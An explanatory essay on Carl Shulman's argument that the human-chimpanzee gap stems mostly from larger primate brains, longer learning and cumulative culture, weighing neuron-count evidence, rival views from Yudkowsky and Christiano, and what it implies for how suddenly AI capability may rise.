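# Carl Shulman on brain size, cultural learning and what the human-chimp gap implies for AI

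## The human-chimp gap and Shulman's answer in outline

The human-chimp gap is the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can think, learn and do. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but they have no language, science or cities, all of which humans have. The two species are close relatives whose last common ancestor lived about 6 million years ago, which left evolution little time to produce the difference.

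Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence, explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees mostly by differences in quantity. He argues that humans have a larger version of the ordinary primate brain, spend longer learning with it, and live in a culture that accumulates knowledge faster than it loses it. He takes this as evidence that AI systems don't need a single great discovery about the design of minds to reach and pass human ability, if their developers keep adding compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run them.

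Forecasters care about apes because evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once, as far as anyone knows, and the last stage was quick. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from the online debate about AI progress, people who expect sudden progress usually argue from how ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees gave rise, in a geologically short time, to a species with art and science. If a small change in mental design caused this, AI developers might stumble on a similar change, and AI might go from modest to overwhelming ability with little warning. If it came from more of what those ancestors already had, AI progress should follow its inputs, which people can measure and project. The disagreement about apes is therefore part of a disagreement about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and how sudden it will be.

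### Shulman and the two main sources

Shulman studied philosophy at Harvard, attended law school at New York University and worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Carl Shulman*. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He also wrote two chapters on brain emulation for the book in which economist Robin Hanson, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues collected an earlier debate on takeoff. Yudkowsky is the main opponent of Shulman's views on brains.

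Shulman makes his argument most fully in two conversations. The first was a written discussion with Yudkowsky and others on 21 and 22 September 2021, which MIRI (2021) published on 4 December as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. It belongs to a series of chat logs that MIRI calls "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The second is a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Patel introduced Shulman as a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He added that many earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman.

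The argument is older than either conversation. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked how independently Shulman, the researcher Paul Christiano and the staff of Open Philanthropy had reached their opinions. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" there. Shulman replied that he "did the brain evolution stuff a long time ago independently", and that Christiano had heard his points and had come up with some of them himself. Their agreement should therefore count for less than two separate judgements. Shulman also admitted that he had shared Yudkowsky's evolutionary worry about the argument, had looked into the proposed explanations, and still found them "not fully satisfying" without finer data on the genetics of cognition.

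### Evolution as an upper bound

Shulman's argument about brains comes after a broader one about evolution as a whole. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, a talk from the years when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, he treated evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If random mutation and selection can produce a feature, engineers with theories and foresight should usually be able to produce it more easily.

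In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how strong this reasoning is. One version of the argument holds that simulating evolution on a fast enough computer would produce intelligence. They estimated that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons, counting 10²⁴ for insects and adding a factor of ten to allow for everything else. Simulating a billion years of such nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ for the fastest supercomputer at the time. Evolution is inefficient, since much selection goes into the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether an engineer who avoided this waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. That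 leaves a looser version of the argument, in which evolution's success suggests that producing intelligence is not extremely difficult.

Both versions assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. This is hard to infer from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By contrast, if no animal had ever evolved sonar, people would still be here to notice that it was missing, so its presence on Earth is some evidence that it evolves easily. Philosophers call this asymmetry an observation selection effect.

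How much damage it does depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if she were a random draw from all observers of the relevant kind. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By self-sampling alone, the probability of heads is 100/101, because everyone has such a room after heads and only one person in a hundred has one after tails. Adding self-indication returns the odds to even, because tails creates a hundred times as many people and so starts out a hundred times as likely as heads.

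Self-indication makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is hard to evolve, because observers would exist on many more planets if it were easy. The paper acknowledges that some readers will find this too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no data. Under self-sampling, if the relevant observers are civilised species, human existence alone doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve, so one has to look for evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would see.

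Other clever animals are evidence of this sort. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The line that led to crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and the line that led to elephants split from it about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, and humans could have existed even if they had not. This is strong evidence against any great obstacle between the first nervous systems and clever animals. It is weaker evidence about human intelligence because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a crow's brain may use algorithms that work well for crows but do not scale, much as a chess program beats people at chess but is of little use for anything else.

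The other clue is the timing of human evolution. A step in evolution is hard if it would, on average, take longer than the Earth stays habitable. When *n* such steps have to happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so with seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the planets that complete them all would do so this early. Larger numbers of steps are progressively less plausible. On planets that complete them all, hard steps also tend to occur at similar intervals, which for the Earth means hundreds of millions of years, so two in quick succession would be a coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the human line has very probably passed through no more than one hard step since it split from the chimpanzee line.

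A limit of one hard step still allows a great leap, which needs only one. In his early talk, Shulman listed a hard step between clever animals and humans among the major possibilities, and noted that in that case chimp-level AI might give little warning of human-level AI. By 2023 he considered the selection effect a minor issue. He told Patel that if the lucky event was the origin of cells or of brains, engineers don't need to repeat it, because they already exist and have computers. This reply covers only luck in the deep past. For luck in the last 6 million years, he relies on the argument about brains.

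### The argument in six steps

In both conversations Shulman moves between neurons, childhood, culture and machines as the talk takes him. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. **Primate brains gain neurons cheaply.** In rodents, brain mass grows much faster than the number of neurons. In primates the two grow nearly in step, and this holds in the cerebral cortex too, the folded outer layer that is central to thought. The human brain follows the same rule. It is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have.
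2. **Humans have more brain and more time to learn.** Their brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and their childhoods are longer. Shulman likens this to an AI developer who builds a bigger model and also trains it for longer.
3. **Most animals cannot profit from either.** A brain burns energy that could otherwise carry its owner through a famine or an infection, and a long childhood is a bad investment for a creature that will probably die before it can use what it has learned.
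4. **Culture raised the return for humans.** Language, tools and teaching gave a child far more worth learning. Once groups gained skills faster than they lost them, they had cumulative culture: knowledge that improves over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Bigger brains then paid for themselves, and evolution kept enlarging them.
5. **Machines escape the animal limits.** Nothing eats a neural network that takes too long to learn. Its developers train it for cognitive ability directly, and an extra unit of training costs them roughly what the previous one did.
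6. **So scaling should work.** Larger models with more training should go on gaining ability, up to the human level and past it. Shulman sees the same pattern in AI's own record, both in its scaling laws (measured regularities that link a model's error to its size, its data or its compute) and in the number of supposedly fundamental limits that have disappeared as models grew.

The neuron counts are measurements, but the story about culture is much harder to test and explains something that happened once. The argument extends to machines only if artificial neural networks, like the primate brain, have a design that keeps getting better as it gets bigger, and no fact about apes can establish that. In 2021 Shulman said that the parallel with machine learning looked compatible with the biology and that he leaned towards it, "although it's not cleanly and conclusively shown".

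### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Like Shulman, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center thinks that size accounts for most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the takeoff debate. His best-known argument, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, is that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so the speed with which humans later acquired them is poor evidence that AI will improve suddenly.

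Yudkowsky argues that evolution had to find better brain algorithms before extra neurons were worth adding. Otherwise, he says, elephants or dinosaurs should have become clever much earlier. Cotra understood him to mean that the main innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and the first clever primates or birds, not between chimpanzees and humans. But a commenter on the transcript thought he would also expect further algorithmic changes in the human line.

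Shulman and Yudkowsky disagree less about speed than the word "gradualist" suggests. Shulman told Yudkowsky that broadly human-level AI would mean an intelligence explosion in less than a year, with AI speeding up its own improvement. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected weaker systems to create a great deal of economic value first. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he also agrees with looking for an innovation that set primates and birds apart from other animals. But where Yudkowsky looks for better software, Shulman proposes a change in "hardware", in how the number of neurons grows with brain mass.

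## Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Shulman's claim that primates gain neurons efficiently, and that the human brain is an ordinary large primate brain, depends on the work of the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Until 2009 nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain. Textbooks said there were 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, none could name the study that number came from.

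### Counting neurons

Neurons are hard to count because their density varies so much across the brain. The traditional method, stereology, counts cells in small samples of sliced tissue and scales up, so a few unrepresentative samples can skew the total. Herculano-Houzel and Lent avoided this problem by turning the brain into a liquid. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent to free the cell nuclei. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shake the liquid until they are evenly spread, count those in four tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. Finally, they add an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what fraction of the cells were neurons.

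Herculano-Houzel found that the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In the figures Shulman quotes from her work, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 40 times as heavy in a rodent, but only about 13 times as heavy in a primate. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives slightly lower exponents, 1.55 and 1.06, which make the figures 35 and 11. The two groups differ because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, while primate neurons stay about the same size. The difference is greatest in the cerebral cortex, where ten times as many neurons means about 55 times the mass in a rodent and about 12 times in a primate.

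Later data have narrowed the gap between primates and other mammals for the brain as a whole. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues pool many kinds of non-primate mammal and use an exponent of 1.29 for how brain mass scales with neuron number, against 1.13 for primates. With ten times the neurons, a non-primate brain would therefore have about 20 times the mass, and a primate brain about 13 times. Primates still have an advantage, but it is mostly in the cortex.

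By the 2009 rules, a 1.5 kg brain, the size of a human one, would have 12 billion neurons in a rodent and 93 billion in a primate. The brains of four men averaged 86 billion. The primate rule fits the human cortex less well, since it predicts 25 billion neurons and the measured average was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel describes this as slightly below expectations, though it is about a third fewer. Humans do not have more cortical neurons than the rule predicts for a primate with a brain that size.

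Earlier researchers had thought the human brain was special because it is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of human weight. Herculano-Houzel doubts that this ratio matters much, because capuchin monkeys have a higher ratio than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. She also found that the human brain is within 10 per cent of the size expected from the brains and bodies of the other primates in her sample, which did not include the great apes. On her account, gorillas are the exception because their bodies are unusually large.

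The counts and estimates for the species that matter most to the argument are these:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion | Counts from four men |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | 28 billion | about 8 billion | Estimates |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Count from one animal |
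| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Count from half of one brain |

The chimpanzee's neuron total is predicted from the primate rule, so it cannot be used to test the rule. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) applies the same rule to fossil skulls. The estimates are about 27 to 35 billion neurons for the australopiths, the small-brained early members of the human line, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and their close relatives, within the modern human range. If these estimates are right, the number of neurons grew about threefold over the fossil record, with several intermediate stages.

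Tripling the number of neurons need not triple ability. Herculano-Houzel thinks that ability may grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be thresholds. Her results support the claim that humans have more of the same hardware, but they do not show that adding it had gradual effects.

### How reliable is the human count?

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. It comes from only four brains, and the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average therefore runs from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but scaling up their neuron counts in proportion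 to weight raises the average only to about 79 billion. The heavier brains among the five also didn't have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Lent (2025) defends the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stresses the difficulty of studying human brains after death.

This uncertainty about the total doesn't undermine Shulman's argument, because any average between 61 and 99 billion neurons is at least five times what a rodent brain of human size would have. The uncertainty about the cortex is a bigger problem. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex are 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. If the lowest is right, and the estimate for chimpanzees isn't too high for the same reason, humans have only about a quarter more cortical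 neurons than chimpanzees, which is a small difference to explain language and science.

### Why not elephants or dinosaurs?

Yudkowsky's objection is that elephants or dinosaurs should have become clever first if size were enough. He argued this in a conversation with Christiano and Cotra shortly before his exchange with Shulman. If intelligence rises smoothly with brain size, and the benefit to survival rises smoothly with intelligence, then large dinosaurs should have evolved high intelligence long before any ape, because a given amount of extra brain takes a smaller share of a large animal's energy. Elephants have a further advantage, because their heads are already big enough and they would not face the human risk of death in childbirth.

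Yudkowsky's explanation is better algorithms, and Cotra pressed him on whether any major improvement had come after the split from chimpanzees. He replied that his model did not strictly require one. He said natural selection is fairly smooth, so "95% of this stuff" should already have been present in the last common ancestor. He still expected many later mutations affecting brain circuits to have spread as human brains expanded, because he doubted apes' algorithms would scale well enough without them. He held this second view strongly, but less strongly than the first.

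Christiano would accept some later changes too. He could imagine one as large as the step from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind modern language models, if about ten such steps had come earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent steps and 243 earlier ones, and Christiano said 27 wasn't plausible. By this point they were arguing about the number of changes, and both had put most of them before the last common ancestor.

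Later changes might show up in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain associated with planning. Yudkowsky said that it had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. But Herculano-Houzel reports that modern measurements have overturned the old belief that humans have an unusually large prefrontal cortex for their brain size. She allows that one part of it, area 10, may have relatively more neurons in humans, and that changes in the wiring beneath the prefrontal cortex may also matter. Her 2009 counts treated the cortex as a single piece, so they could not detect a shift in how neurons are distributed between regions. A brain can have the total number of neurons that the primate rule predicts and still have different circuits.

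### Shulman's replies

Shulman first argues that intelligence is worth less to an elephant than to a human. He cites estimates that the correlation between IQ and success at work ranges from 0.6 or more for scientists to about 0.2 for simple manual labour. For an animal that has no hands, or that spends its life grazing, he supposes the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05. That would make the return on intelligence four to ten times lower.

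But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human. Energy use grows roughly as body mass to the power 3/4, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy (or 12 times, if the exponent is 2/3, which Shulman also considers possible). If the same extra brain takes a sixteenth as large a share of an elephant's energy as of a human's, and brings a quarter to a tenth of the benefit, the elephant still gets 1.6 to 4 times as much benefit relative to the share of energy used. Shulman raised the body-size problem himself, so he was not offering low returns as a complete answer. The figures for animals are also guesses, extrapolated from human labour markets.

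The reply works better for dinosaurs if they were cold-blooded. In that case, he says, they would have had about a tenth of the energy budget of a same-sized mammal, and a dinosaur as heavy as an elephant would have had only 1.6 times the budget of a human. Researchers still disagree about dinosaur metabolism.

For elephants, then, the explanation must lie mostly in how their brains are built. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5 per cent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant had 45. The extra neurons may control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much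 as a human's but has a third as many neurons.

An elephant could not easily match the human number of cortical neurons by growing a larger cortex. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, elephants' relatives follow the same scaling rules as rodents. By the rodent rule, an elephant would need a cortex of about 18 kg, about twice the weight of a blue whale's entire brain. Shulman adds that signals take longer to cross a large, sparse brain, so a primate or bird should be able to think faster than an elephant with the same number of neurons. He does not estimate how much difference this makes.

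However, sparse neurons do not obviously pose an energy problem. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that across six species from mouse to human, each neuron uses about the same amount of energy regardless of its size. If that holds for elephants, an additional neuron uses no more energy in an elephant than in a human, and the elephant has much more energy available. The obstacle to adding neurons would have to be the bulk of the brain and the signal delay.

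Elephants never evolved the small, densely packed neurons that primates have. Christiano's explanation was that evolution does not produce everything that an animal's metabolism would allow. Birds get more ability out of less brain than primates do, and primates have not evolved to match them. He conceded that his view takes "a modest predictive hit" because large animals are not much smarter. Primates became intelligent first, but he thought elephants would probably have done so too, given tens of millions more years, or perhaps 100 million.

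I think the elephant shows that something had to change before a bigger brain was worth having. It doesn't show that the change was in software, or that it came after the split from chimpanzees. Shulman's argument requires only that chimpanzees already had whatever changed.

### Whales and dinosaurs

Whales are a harder case because some may have more cortical neurons than humans. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology on ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the figure the same method gives for humans. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain human cognitive superiority, at least over whales. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019), Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues ranked the killer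 whale above all other mammals, including humans, in number of cortical neurons.

Herculano-Houzel's group thinks such estimates are far too high. Earlier researchers used stereology to estimate that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, but when Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted nuclei they found 3.2 billion, in line with what they expected from the whale's hoofed relatives on land. They attribute the earlier figure to undersampling. The earlier researchers had counted no more than 215 neurons in each brain, according to Darwinian Conservatism's *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026). Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198. Stereology can work well, though. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that in one region of the chimpanzee cortex, stereology's estimate came within 5 per cent of those from the nuclei-counting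 methods.

The minke result makes the higher figures doubtful, but it comes from half of one brain, and minke whales are not closely related to pilot whales or killer whales. For her 2018 dissertation, Avelino-de-Souza counted nuclei from a short-finned pilot whale and got 11.8 billion cortical neurons, where Herculano-Houzel had predicted about 3 billion. Herculano-Houzel told the blog Darwinian Conservatism that the brain had been in preservative for so long that the team couldn't be sure which nuclei belonged to neurons. She plans to count a fresher beluga whale brain. If the high counts for pilot whales are right, having many cortical neurons cannot be enough to produce human-like intelligence, and Shulman would have to rely much more on hands, language and culture.

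Dinosaur neuron counts have to be estimated from skulls. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many forebrain neurons as a baboon. In 2024 Kai Caspar and colleagues re-examined the evidence, estimated far fewer, and questioned whether neuron counts are a good guide to the intelligence of extinct animals. The lower estimates would support Shulman's view, because they would mean that large dinosaurs lacked the hardware. The higher ones would strengthen Yudkowsky's objection, because some dinosaurs would have had as many neurons as a monkey and a far larger body to supply them with energy.

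### Brain size among living humans

Shulman and Christiano also draw on differences among people. Shulman told Patel that large MRI studies find a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and that the standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent. In 2021 he gave a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for errors in measuring ability. He counts doubling brain size as an increase of about eight standard deviations. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.25 gives a gain of two standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points.

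Human brains are three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which is a little more than one and a half doublings. By the same reckoning, that difference is worth 3.2 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.25, and 3.8 if it is 0.3. Christiano gave Yudkowsky a similar figure of 4, which would put a chimpanzee level with a human who has an IQ of 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be much less capable than such an extrapolation implied. When they seemed to him to be roughly as capable as it implied, he took more seriously the idea that size explains most of the gap.

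However, the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Shulman's method assumes that each doubling of brain size raises IQ by the same amount, but one could just as well assume that each gram does. A brain a third of the human size is 67 per cent smaller, or a little under seven standard deviations, so the second assumption predicts a loss of only about 1.7 standard deviations, for an IQ of 75. Human data cannot settle which method is right, because healthy adults do not have brains anywhere near that small. Yudkowsky made the related point that people with an IQ of 40 are a poor model of a scaled-down human, because most of them have suffered some kind of damage.

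The correlation among people may also have nothing to do with the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying her rules to individuals of the same species. Her preliminary data on rats showed no link between brain size and neuron number, and neither did the five women's brains or the ten pilot whales. She also cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general ability within families. Something else that varies with brain size may cause the correlation in the wider population. If so, extrapolating from that correlation to the difference between two species tells us very little.

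Even on Shulman's figures, brain size accounts for a minority of the genetic influences on ability. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between the two. He suspects that much of the remaining variation comes from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, and that some of it affects attention, the length of childhood or the motivation to follow a long chain of thought. This is compatible with both his view and the changes in brain circuits that Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky suggests looking for genes that affect the brain without affecting its size, and working out when their mutations arose. Shulman also wants such data, and without it he only leans towards his own account.

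## Why humans kept investing in brains and learning

If primates can add neurons so easily, it is odd that only humans added so many. Shulman argues that for almost every animal, the drawbacks of extra neurons outweigh the benefits.

### What brains and childhoods cost

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and more in young children. Shulman told Patel that a person who needed a fifth less energy would be much more likely to survive a famine. That energy could instead go to the immune system, which people's survival depended on for most of history, or to the muscles used to throw a spear.

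Learning also takes time, and an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. Shulman imagines a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months. A quarter of these animals survive for six months, and one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) survives for 30. He concludes that 30 months of learning cuts the eventual benefit by a factor of 1,024. Compared with learning for only three months, which half the animals survive, the factor is 512. Each further three months of childhood is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the value of what the survivors have learned.

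This exaggerates the disadvantage of a long childhood, because it assumes that a young animal gains nothing from learning until it has finished. But if the risk of death is constant, the chance of surviving childhood shrinks exponentially with its length, so a lower death rate makes a big difference. If the imaginary animal's death rate fell to a tenth of what it was, half of the young would survive for 30 months. Humans are large and long-lived, so a long childhood could be worth the risk when there was enough to learn.

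### A close call, even for humans

Patel asked why evolution hasn't made everyone as clever as the cleverest people, if intelligence is so useful. Shulman replied that even in recent history there seems to have been "a pretty close balance" between its drawbacks and benefits. Doubling the brain's size would raise its energy use from 20 to 40 per cent of the body's present budget and add 30 IQ points, a figure he derives from brain scans. He compared this with the modern return on ability, an increase in income of "one or two percent". A return of 5 or 10 per cent, he said, might have justified bigger brains.

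He did not say how much extra ability it takes to raise income by that 1 or 2 per cent. If he meant a single IQ point, 30 points would compound to between 35 and 81 per cent more income, while the body's energy needs would rise by only 20 per cent. Modern income is a poor guide to how much food an ancient hunter could bring home, but on that reading Shulman's figures suggest that a bigger brain was well worth the extra energy.

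Shulman also makes an argument from mutations that doesn't depend on income. Every generation brings new mutations that damage every system in the body, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce survival and reproduction. If malaria kills more people than slightly poorer planning does, selection will remove mutations that weaken resistance to malaria first, and those that impair the brain will last longer. When a variant that helps people digest a new food spreads, harmful variants near it in the genome can spread with it. Shulman gave schizophrenia as an example in his discussion with Yudkowsky. Mutations in many places in the genome can raise the risk of it, so new ones keep arising as selection removes the old.

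Ancient DNA offers a partial check. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether variants became steadily more or less common over time, after allowing for migration and ancestry. For each trait, they also combined the variants that predict it today into a single score. The score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for schizophrenia fell by the same amount.

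The rise is measured in standard deviations of the genetic score, not of intelligence itself, so it doesn't amount to 11 IQ points. It was also slow, at about 0.002 standard deviations per generation over some 350 generations, and nearly all of it happened more than 2,000 years ago. This fits Shulman's statement that selection on cognitive ability was not strong or rapid, but it doesn't fit a balance so exact that selection had no direction, at least in this region.

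Other results in the same paper support him more clearly. The variants under the strongest selection were three to eight times as likely as comparable ones to affect blood, immunity or inflammation, but no more likely to affect mental traits. Akbari and colleagues think this is partly because a great many variants each affect the brain slightly, which makes selection on any single one hard to detect. They found no sign of selection on brain volume.

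They caution that the rising score may reflect selection on something else, because nobody took intelligence tests in the Bronze Age and many of the same variants also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but no change in the part of the score linked to language. Because both studies cover the same region, their agreement provides little evidence about the rest of the world. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, searched five regions and found 31 signals of selection, including well-known ones for diet, pigmentation and immunity. Of these, 24 were in Europe and none were in Africa or South Asia, where they had less power to detect selection.

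All this evidence is about people whose brains were already as large as ours, so it cannot show what selection favoured during the two million years when brains were growing.

### How culture raised the return

Many animals live in groups and play when young, so Patel wondered why none of them had taken the same path as humans. Shulman answered that evolution favours traits that leave more surviving offspring now, not those that would only help later. Social animals do have larger brains on average, partly because it helps to remember who is dangerous and who has returned a favour. But in most species, investing more in brains stops increasing the number of surviving offspring well before the point where a mind could easily develop language and technology.

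Shulman argues that humans got past this point because they had so much to learn from one another. A child whose elders can make spears, track animals and explain what they are doing learns more useful things per minute than a young chimpanzee. This makes a bigger brain, a longer childhood and a stronger interest in what other people do more useful. Better learners then add to what the next generation can learn. Culture also makes the brain easier to feed, since hunting brings in more food and cooking makes food easier to digest. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) that cooking in turn changed the body, giving humans small stomachs, short colons and weak jaws.

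The human urge to copy shows how culture changes what counts as clever. Levy (2022), in *Culturing Belief*, describes a 1993 experiment in which researchers pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines down, and many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who watched turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked better, but children tended to copy the inefficient method.

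Copying without understanding is a good policy when the reasons for a technique are hard to see, even if it makes chimpanzees look like the better engineers here. Indigenous Americans cooked maize with wood ash or lime, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a deadly disease. When asked why, people often said only that it was their custom, so a learner who dropped steps that seemed pointless would have dropped this one. Europeans who adopted maize without this treatment got pellagra, and doctors didn't find the cause until the twentieth century.

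### Invention and loss

The feedback can start only if a group gains skills faster than it loses them. Shulman says other primates don't manage this. A chimpanzee may discover a new trick and its neighbours may copy it, but they don't actively teach it, so the group easily forgets it. Humans can lose skills too. Levy recounts how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the group lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks and snow houses. The survivors badly needed both but could not reinvent them, and their numbers declined until another group retaught them the skills around 1862.

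Shulman's larger-scale evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared landmasses that had little contact with one another. Shulman says that technology advanced fastest in Eurasia, the largest connected area, and more slowly in the Americas and Australia, while Tasmania, the smallest of his examples, lost technology. A larger population has more inventors and is less likely to lose a skill through the deaths of the few people who know it. But the comparison involves only a few landmasses, which also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

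Tasmania is the most detailed case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich reports that by the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, after which the bone tools disappeared.

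Shulman mentions lost fishing techniques, which are the most disputed part of the Tasmanian story. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing. He also rejects the suggestion that a simple toolkit suited a cold coast, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, further south in a similar climate, used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes.

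His explanation is a model in which *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. The most likely result is a skill that falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for things that are hard to imitate. Results also vary, by an amount β. This variation helps, because a few learners surpass their model through luck or experiment, and everyone can then copy them. In each generation, the group's average skill *z* changes by

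Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many people's results to choose from, and it grows with the logarithm of the population. Skill improves only if the number of learners exceeds a critical size:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose that β is 1. A skill with an α of 7 then needs about 616 learners, and a harder one with an α of 8 needs about 1,674. Henrich estimates that learners of a given skill in Tasmania had a pool of 800 to 1,000 people to choose from, so Tasmanians would have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one. This matches the general pattern, in which stone tools improved slightly while more complex equipment disappeared. But the values of α and β here are invented, and Henrich could only hope that researchers would measure them in experiments for real tools.

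The formula also bears on the dispute about sudden progress, because it implies that a modest improvement in learning can start a long accumulation of culture without an equally large change in the brain. In a group of 1,000, the harder skill gets worse every generation when its α is 8, but improves every generation if teaching or clearer speech lowers α to 7.

Critics argued in 2016 that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. They said that models linking the two produce this effect only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Henrich and others replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna cite American patent records from 1880 to 1940,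 which show that counties with more people produced more inventions per person. But they add that too much contact can slow innovation, because everyone adopts the same early solution and neglects alternatives that might have been better.

The patent records come from a society with schools, printing and railways, so they can't show that population size mattered in the Stone Age. Shulman's general claim about gains and losses is more likely to be right than the claim that population size determines which is larger.

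### Did culture make the brain grow?

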